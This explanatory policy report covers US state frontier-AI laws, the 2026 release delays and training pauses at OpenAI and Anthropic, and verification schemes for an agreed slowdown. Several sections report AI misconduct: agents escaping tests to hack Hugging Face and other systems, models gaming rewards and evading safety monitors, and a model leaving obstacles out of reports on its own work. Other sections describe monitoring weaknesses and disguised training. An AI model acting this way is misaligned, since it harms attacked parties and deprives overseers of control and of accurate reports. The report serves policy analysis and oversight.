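New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. As passed, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Deployment included a company's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Developers had to keep test records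 detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The attorney general could seek court orders and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the draft imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had proposed scaling the bill back after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Ha's TechCrunch article *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended law closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

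The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly version of the amendments, repeals and replaces the earlier text. It drops the ban on dangerous deployment, the court orders and the duty to keep repeatable test records. It also cuts the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, and narrows "deploy" to mean only making a model available to others.

The amendments also narrowed the incidents that companies must report. Under the June 2025 text, companies would have had to report a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The final text covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic damage. Beyond these, it covers only cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this materially raises catastrophic risk, excluding tests designed to elicit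 such deception. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone, its developer would probably have had to report it under the June 2025 text, but could argue that the final text doesn't require a report.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, will oversee the state's law and can add reporting requirements by regulation. Dickens's hope that a modest regulator might later administer stricter rules is therefore better founded in New York than in California, where incident reports go to the emergency services office.

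### Replacement, or the most that could pass

The sequence of texts shows how far the requirements fell and how much Illinois restored.

| Text | Shutdown capability | Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Annual outside audit | Highest first fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Yes | Yes | From 2026 | 10% of the training run's computing cost |
| RAISE, as passed June 2025 | No | Yes | No | $10 million |
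| SB 53, signed September 2025 | No | No | No | $1 million |
| RAISE, as amended March 2026 | No | No | No | $1 million |
| SB 315, signed July 2026 | No | No | From 2028 | $1 million |

New York offers the best evidence that a weak law displaced a strong one. Its legislators had already voted for the ban on dangerous deployment, but Newsom signed SB 53 before Hochul decided on their bill. This gave her a ready-made alternative that the same companies would soon have to follow in California. If California had enacted SB 1047 instead, aligning the two states would have strengthened New York's law.

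However, Hochul could have vetoed the bill, as Newsom did with SB 1047 when no milder state law existed to take its place. Legislators who accept a governor's amendments may be settling for the strongest law they can get.

Evidence from other kinds of AI law supports this second explanation. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, tracked 210 bills in 42 states and found a general shift in 2025 from governance duties, such as impact assessments, towards disclosure. Sponsors removed or narrowed governance requirements to get bills passed. Connecticut's senators reduced a broad bill on high-risk AI to mostly transparency requirements, but it still did not become law. Only about 3% of the bills categorised in the report concerned frontier or foundation models, so SB 53 cannot explain most of this shift, and a shared political cause is more plausible. *With SB 53, California puts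 AI disclosure requirements on the map*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points to heavy business resistance and discouragement from the federal government.

Governors' vetoes and industry pressure seem to have limited how strict a law could pass, and California's law probably lowered that limit in New York. Even the stronger versions were not training pauses, so these cases are better evidence about strict and mild deployment rules than about whether mild rules prevent a halt in training.

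The state laws legally displace one kind of pause, a ban imposed by a local government. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since January 2025 that specifically concerns how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a Californian city could not ban frontier training on those grounds. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Illinois has also reserved AI regulation to the state. Losing local bans matters little in practice, because a developer could move its training to another city. A federal law could in turn preempt SB 53.

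### From disclosure to audits

Supporters of SB 53 saw it as a first step, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 and the state became the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a shift from transparency to verification.

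The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it has deviated and how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and their pay cannot depend on the result.

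The Illinois audit checks compliance, so an auditor could find that a company had followed its framework perfectly even if the framework allowed it to train and release a very dangerous model. The audits in SB 1047 would also have checked compliance, but with a law that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk. Illinois has revived the audit requirement but not this ban, which was the strictest rule the auditors would have checked.

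The developer also still chooses and pays its auditor. Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed the quality of outside checks. Under AB 1405, AI auditors would register with the state. Under SB 813, the state would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would give developers some protection in lawsuits. Weak certification could then substitute for some of the pressure that liability puts on developers.

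The timing helps separate the effect of earlier laws from the effect of alarm. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill had broad bipartisan support and passed the legislature by 29 May. Pritzker signed it days before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in mid-July, so that incident cannot explain the audit requirement. Alarm from other sources may still have helped the bill pass.

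A reader argued to Campos in 2023 that an early AI law makes a better one easier to pass, and Illinois fits that claim. Its legislators took California's definitions and added a duty, which is less work than designing a law from scratch. OpenAI has also endorsed the three states' common framework as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. That support could make it easier for audits to spread, but it could also help make compliance audits the most that any state requires.

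### What the laws have brought to light

The most visible product of these laws is the published framework. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all reported consistently or in enough detail. The law lets companies put the required information in the reports they already issue with new models. The main gains are that companies can no longer stop publishing, must explain material changes and risk fines for misleading statements.

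Incident reports have added little to public knowledge because the state laws restrict and delay publication. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised, aggregated annual summary is due in January 2027 at the earliest. New York's summaries begin in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. California officials may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, so a report could alarm politicians without the public hearing about it.

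The incidents of summer 2026 became known by means other than reports under these laws. Hugging Face itself disclosed the July attack, and OpenAI then traced the attack to its own agents and published a technical report in August. Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force at the time. OpenAI may also have filed a confidential report under it, but outsiders would not necessarily know. It is uncertain whether the law required one, because the attack began inside a test of the agents' hacking ability and nobody was physically hurt.

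In this case the public learned what happened from a victim with its own reasons to speak, not through the first of Dickens's routes towards a pause, in which compulsory disclosure reveals alarming behaviour. The laws might matter more when only the developer has witnessed an incident, though a confidential report would still have to reach someone willing to act on it.

### The sponsors' call for a pacing agreement

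On 3 September 2026, five legislators who had sponsored the three state laws called on all frontier laboratories to go beyond those laws and immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, 2026). The companies would negotiate the framework jointly, and third parties would be able to verify it. The legislators wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe".

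Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development, which may not mean halting it. The sponsors wanted the laboratories to work together until progress on safety was demonstrably ahead of progress on capabilities, but they named no compute threshold, speed limit or penalty. They turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They said of the voluntary agreement that "we do not view this as a replacement for robust actions" by state, federal or international authorities.

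The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), published the next day, presents the three laws as a sequence in which New York built on SB 53 and Illinois then added auditors. New York's final text did build on SB 53, but its legislature had passed the stronger version before SB 53 became law. Neither the statement nor the press release mentions a fine under the laws or an incident they had exposed. The sponsors had good reason to publicize either one, so the omission is weak evidence that they knew of none.

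The statement counts against the idea that passing a mild law leaves its supporters satisfied. It also shows one way the laws may help the case for slowing down, since the sponsors cited their role in passing them when they made the appeal. But the sponsors were always among the legislators most worried about AI. Wiener had written SB 1047 two years earlier and did not need SB 53 to persuade him that stronger measures were necessary. The sponsors said that recent reports of agents hacking companies had made the danger much clearer, and Wiener's office linked the call to the attack on Hugging Face. A legislator who had opposed SB 1047, voted for SB 53 and then used information disclosed under it to argue for a slowdown would be much stronger evidence that disclosure laws lead towards a pause.

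## Delayed releases and paused training at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

When the sponsors of the state laws made their appeal in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had already stopped some of their work, although no law required them to. Between April and November, the two companies held back finished models and paused parts of their training, and OpenAI stopped running its newest models in-house for 11 days. The stops covered different activities, so they can be used to compare what work continues during a release delay and during a training pause.

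### What the companies stopped

| When (2026) | What stopped | How long | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | General release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | No end date | In-house use, use by selected partners, work on successors |
| July to August | Some training of OpenAI's latest models | Two weeks | Other research and product work |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Some weeks | Smaller training runs and tests |
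| August | Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Training in other environments |
| 20 September | OpenAI's reinforcement learning and in-house use of frontier models | 11 days | Public use of released models |
| Autumn | Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back in mid-November | Work on GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November |

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model was far better at hacking than its predecessors, so the company gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on the card, Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model without making it generally available.

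OpenAI paused some of its work on models in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July. The agents also hacked four other services, Fortune (2026) reported. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks by trial and error, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores.

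A separate concern about hacking prolonged the disruption. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework. A model at that level could break into many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, with the model's strongest hacking abilities available only to a small group of testers.

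Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In July it had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during tests. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the training environments it considered riskier. By 31 August most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

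OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. That month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI later cited the model as an example of holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

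Most of this work has since resumed. OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and in-house use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before the restart, the company had teams of agents attack its defences, then closed the routes they found to escape and reach the live internet. Frontier models still train without internet access, using stored copies of web pages, and OpenAI has not said what improvements would justify reconnecting them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

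OpenAI itself decided when its fixes were good enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

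### Harm during testing

The Hugging Face attack began in a test, so it did not depend on anyone releasing a model. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. Testers often switch such safeguards off because they cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. A rule that requires safeguards only at release would therefore not have made this test safer.

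Outside testers had similar trouble. Britain's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access during a hacking test, and in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests and was ready to resume most of its work by 1 October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also reported that a configuration mistake at Irregular, a testing company, gave models internet access during tests that Irregular had meant to isolate.

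These incidents weaken one argument for delaying releases, which is that delays allow more time for testing. The extra time is useful only if the tests are safe to run, and each extra test of a dangerous model is another chance for it to escape. But developers and governments need the test results to decide when a model is safe to release or when a pause can end.

A pause on new training would not have prevented most of these incidents either. The agents in the hacking tests had already learned their skills, and a pause that leaves existing models open to study would have allowed the tests. But the Press Trust of India reported that the September escape happened during a training run, so a pause already in force would have prevented it.

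Training can also make a model more willing to do harm later. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 of its own environments in which models could earn high scores by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour, but the experiment supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that some dangers develop before release.

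A pause can give staff time to fix the cause of a problem. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began to game its rewards, then resumed from an earlier copy. In April, it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Neither step halted training for long or prevented the later incidents, which Anthropic suspects were partly due to flaws it had missed.

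A release delay can lead to the same repairs if the company retrains a model that fails its tests. But the company then finds the fault late, after staff may have been using the model for weeks.

### What a release delay leaves running

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview in-house on 24 February, six weeks before it announced that it would not release the model to the public. About two months after the announcement, it launched two successors, Claude Fable 5 for general use and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5 for selected organisations. Withholding Mythos Preview from the public reduced the number of people who could misuse it, but did not stop Anthropic from developing more powerful models.

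GPT-6.1 Astra fits the same pattern. OpenAI held it back and then released GPT-6.2 Astra less than seven weeks after restarting frontier training. According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the September release, on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. The card compares the new model with the one already on sale, so it does not show whether OpenAI fixed the faults that kept it from releasing GPT-6.1.

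GPT-6.2 Astra also shows why in-house use matters for the speed of AI research. It is the first model OpenAI has released at the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its safety framework. The tests for this level include finding out why real OpenAI experiments failed and shortening the time needed to train a small language model. OpenAI's staff were already using the model in-house. A company that delays the release of such a model loses sales, but its staff can still use the model for research.

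The same system card describes how in-house use could do damage that nobody notices. A model working as a researcher might alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead staff about an experiment. If these errors passed review, they could compromise the safety measures for later models. A release delay would not prevent this, and a long one would give the model more time to work on its successors, so developers also need to monitor in-house use during any delay. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors, which slows research somewhat even when nothing is paused.

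### What a training pause leaves running

A training pause has the reverse gap. Released models stay in use, and developers can make them more capable without another large training run.

One way is to use more computation when running the model, by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give it an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). This works best where success is easy to recognise, as in mathematics, programming and hacking. The gain is smaller for open-ended questions, where good answers are harder to identify.

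Better tools can add as much. A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, gives it tools and feeds back the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models handle unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the test, obtained that score with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing context. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the same model scored 62.7% on the same day. Few tests will show such a large difference, but a training pause in force that day would have allowed both results.

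A training pause would still have some value despite such gains, because a harness draws on abilities that the model already has, and each extra attempt costs money. But if a pause began today, it would stop new training runs from getting larger, while the danger could still rise as tools improved. Regulators would need to keep testing released models and be able to restrict their use. Those are deployment-side rules, so a training pause would work better alongside them than as a replacement.

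### The compute overhang

Critics of the 2023 open letter expected progress to jump after a pause because unused computing capacity, known as a compute overhang, would build up during it. Suppose the largest training run a company can afford triples every year, and a two-year pause limits runs to today's size. Without the pause, the company would train models with 3 and then 9 times as much computation as today. With it, the first model after the pause could use 9 times as much as the last one, and nobody would have studied a model in between. Better training methods discovered during the pause would enlarge the jump.

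One reply is that the jump only takes developers to where they would have been anyway, and they arrive with two more years of safety research. Whether that research justifies the jump depends on how much safety researchers can learn without newer models to study, and people who worry about the overhang tend to think they can learn little.

The pause could also slow the growth of the overhang. Companies buy chips partly to train larger models, so they might buy fewer during a pause. If the largest training run they could afford grew by only 50% a year, the jump after two years would be 2.25-fold instead of 9-fold. However, companies also use chips to serve customers, and strong demand for existing models could keep them buying.

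Governments could also raise the limit in steps, for example to 3 times today's size at the end of the pause and 9 times six months later, with tests in between. This would restore the missing intermediate model. It requires an authority that can still enforce a limit after the pause formally ends, when the companies will be most eager to proceed.

In-house AI research makes the overhang harder to control. If developers may run their best models without restriction during a pause, those models can help find better training methods to use when it ends. OpenAI's September pause covered in-house use as well as reinforcement learning, so it prevented this while it lasted.

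The pauses of 2026 were too short to test the argument. At the threefold annual growth in the example, the largest training run a developer can afford grows by about 3% in 11 days. The pauses are better evidence that a developer can stop and restart training than that a long halt would be safe to end.

### Delays that the government asked for or imposed

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government early access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Compliance is voluntary. The administration abandoned an earlier draft that had a longer window.

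The window might not delay a release if the company shares the model while still running its own tests. Even a full 30-day delay would be similar to the one OpenAI chose for Astra, whose release began 27 days after the company warned about the model's hacking ability. It would also be shorter than the six weeks Anthropic spent using Mythos Preview in-house before announcing it.

A longer window would give officials more time to repeat the developer's tests and warn the operators of vulnerable systems. It would also extend the period in which only the developer and the government had the model. Unless the extra time came with conditions on in-house use and further training, it would mainly affect customers and the developer's income. The order's practical value therefore lies mostly in the information it gives officials, who could use it to argue for stronger action but cannot insist on a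 delay because the arrangement is voluntary.

That same month the government used a much stronger power against a released model. According to the law firm Steptoe, a Commerce Department export-control directive forced Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its launch. The directive restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

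Federal officials can thus take a frontier model off the market almost immediately, without a new law. But export controls govern what foreigners may receive, so they are a poor basis for stopping an American company from training a model in the United States. The episode did more to make emergency withdrawals familiar than to bring a training pause closer. It may also have made companies and their customers warier of giving the government broader powers.

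### Whether delays relieve pressure or make stopping familiar

OpenAI's conduct somewhat supports the view that stopping becomes easier with practice. In the summer, it paused selected training and restored other work in stages. Two months later, it responded to a smaller incident with a wider pause, stopping all reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. By November, it was describing pauses and withheld releases as a normal part of developing models. These pauses weaken the claim that a leading company cannot risk stopping even briefly.

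Competition may explain some of this willingness. OpenAI paused first, and Anthropic paused while its main rival was also held up, so neither fell far behind the other. OpenAI still reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that pauses alone has a reason to want its rivals under the same restriction, and Anthropic called for coordinated pacing across the industry in its account of its own pauses. This incentive could plausibly lead from voluntary pauses to binding ones, but it could equally lead companies to prefer an agreement they write themselves.

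Pauses that last days or weeks and end when the company decides its repairs are done have become familiar. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign and argued that the aim should be "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. That approach requires someone to judge how much time is enough, and so far the developers have done so. Short pauses may also make a long one seem unnecessary, since each time the company can report that it found the problem, fixed it and moved on.

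Evidence that the pauses relieved political pressure is thin. Senator Sanders's office announced his pause bill 16 days after OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause, and he introduced it while OpenAI's second pause was still in force. But Sanders wanted far more than the companies were offering, so the pauses were never likely to reassure him. The same incidents drove both the pauses and the demand for legislation, which could hide a calming effect on less committed legislators. Anthropic's April decision on Mythos Preview avoids part of this problem because it came before the summer's incidents. Two months later the administration settled for a voluntary 30-day window, but many other pressures could explain that choice, including its reluctance to slow American companies.

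## Calls for an agreed slowdown and the audits that would verify it

A company that stops alone risks losing its lead, and by late July 2026 many people inside the frontier companies wanted a way to slow down together. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter by the next day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

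The signatories asked for the ability to slow down without calling for a slowdown itself. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). People who disagreed about whether to use that option could all sign. A government that later wanted a full training pause could use the same tools.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), nine days after the sponsors of the state laws called for a pacing agreement. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

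Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He now believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
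2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk was describing a delay in release, so the apparent consensus on pacing covered both slower development and later release.

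### Why the evaluators come first

Amodei called the evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the underlying dilemma, in which every company may prefer that all of them slow down, but each does best if it carries on while the others slow. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if its rivals did so "in a verifiable manner".

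Verification has to make detection likely enough that developers who have agreed to limit training do at least as well by complying as by cheating. Suppose a developer that secretly continues gains *g* if nobody notices and loses *L* if somebody does, and the probability of detection is *p*. Cheating is then worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* on average. If complying is worth zero, it is at least as good as cheating when *p* is at least *g*/(*g* + *L*). In the table, *g* is 10.

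| Loss if caught | Detection probability needed | Value of cheating at *p* = 0.1 | Value of cheating at *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.25 | 6 | −6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 |

An audit that raises the chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.4 secures the agreement with the heavy penalty but not the one with the light penalty, because at 0.4 the penalty must be at least 15. Better audits can therefore make up for weaker penalties up to a point, but in this model an audit has no effect without a penalty.

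The calculation assumes that compliance is equally attractive whatever rivals do, but a company that suspects the others of cheating expects to fall behind if it complies. It also assumes that detection cancels the gain from cheating, but a company caught after its training run has finished still has the model. And as AI takes over more research, a few months of secret training may become more valuable, which would raise *g* and therefore the detection rate that an agreement needs.

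False accusations also raise the detection rate needed to deter cheating. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest company 10% of the time and it suffers the same loss of 30, it loses 3 on average by complying, and the required rate rises from 0.25 to 0.325. But a company that fears a catastrophe from its own models gains less by cheating than the example assumes, so it might comply under weaker checks.

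### From auditing a model to verifying a halt

An auditor of a released model examines something the developer has chosen to present. The audit may show that the model is dangerous or that its safeguards fail, but it can't show that the company isn't training another model elsewhere. To confirm that training has stopped, inspectors need to know where the chips are, what they are computing and whether the records match. Evaluators embedded in a company can see more than such an auditor because they can observe training there, but they learn nothing about companies or countries that don't let them in.

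The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, has drafted a treaty that shows how much a verified halt would involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The ban's threshold is a tenth of the one for notifying the European Commission and a hundredth of the one in the American state laws, so the existing laws would miss many of the runs that the treaty prohibits.

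Under the draft, intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips through sales records, power use, informants and surprise inspections, while the coalition would track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would pass the monitoring threshold in about 18 days but would need roughly five years to reach the threshold for the ban.

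The long wait would shrink as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 9 × 10^24 operations today would fit under the ban's limit in two years. They therefore want to restrict research into better methods too, and to check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Inspectors would also examine the permitted medium-sized runs for forbidden methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how inspectors might review the code and training data.

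Inspectors would initially have ongoing physical access to the chips so that they could distinguish training from inference (running finished models), which would let companies keep serving customers. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes one method, which uses a power meter to detect the regular rhythm of chips training in step, hidden among ordinary inference. The best disguise the researchers found still escaped detection after a day in about one run in seven, and it needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

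That is a detection rate of about 0.86, well above both thresholds in the example, and the extra computation also reduces the gain from cheating. But finding chips is as important as monitoring them, because a meter only detects cheating at the site where it is installed. If inspectors have only a 50% chance of knowing about the site, the rate falls to 0.43, which would again be enough to secure the agreement with the heavy penalty but not the other.

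Some of the necessary methods already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses a last resort for states that don't trust the monitoring, which is to switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. A shutdown would be far easier to verify than a ban on training alone, but it would also end the income from existing models.

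Company audits would be only part of such a system. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) includes audits of declared training runs, which catch false declarations after the fact, alongside cameras, inspectors, controls built into chips and advance approval. Scher and colleagues, who strongly support a halt, expect lighter measures to reinforce it politically. They acknowledge that the will for their treaty doesn't exist, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding restrictions in stages, as past arms control agreements did.

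### Objections to an agreed slowdown

According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused to support a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, instead told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead", in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He argued that their companies led the field and could slow down without anyone's permission, so they did not need a suspension of antitrust law, a new approval process or evaluators to police competitors who were far from the frontier.

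OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training that summer without permission, which supports Sacks's point, but those pauses lasted only weeks. A long slowdown by one company would depend on what the other did, and Sacks wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for the two "to agree not to build it". Antitrust law restricts this kind of agreement between competitors.

By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs relied on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal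 agreement* (2026) reports that the suit claims a slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on pace. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies questioned whether it would strengthen the largest companies. In October the administration dismissed the industry's request for an exemption as "moat-digging" (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

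Antitrust law favours audits over joint limits. A company can admit evaluators without any agreement with its rivals, but it risks a lawsuit if it agrees with those rivals to train more slowly. The law could therefore steer a worried industry towards deployment-side rules even if its leaders would prefer a slowdown. It also gives those leaders a reason to want legislation, because Congress could set a limit that companies obeyed without a private agreement.

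Competition with China is a harder problem. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused American companies of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down. Sacks also thought China very unlikely to join an agreement. Amodei proposed preserving the American lead during a slowdown by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and preventing the theft of models.

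The United States' lead over China limits how much it can delay AI development by slowing down alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Slowing to half speed would make a six-month lead last a year, but American developers would make six months' progress in that year, so the delay would still be six months. To gain the one or two years that Amodei wants, the United States would need a longer lead or Chinese participation. China's minister of state security has warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party, which suggests some shared interest, though not a willingness to let American inspectors into data centres.

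Others suspected the companies' motives. Sacks called the campaign a possible bid for regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to keep out competitors. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic would face lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers wanted reliable models anyway. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

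The suspicion of self-interest is more plausible for some rules than for others. A limit on the pace of the most advanced models hurts the leaders most, because companies further behind can use the time to catch up. A fixed cost is a heavier burden for smaller companies. For example, a $10 million audit would take 2% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million but only 0.02% of one earning $50 billion. Self-interest also doesn't fully explain the employees' letter, since a slowdown could reduce the value of the signatories' own shares. The suspicion is still a good reason not to let the leading companies choose the limits or the inspectors.

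### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its main provisions. Each company promised to:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking;
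- have an internal team check that these controls work;
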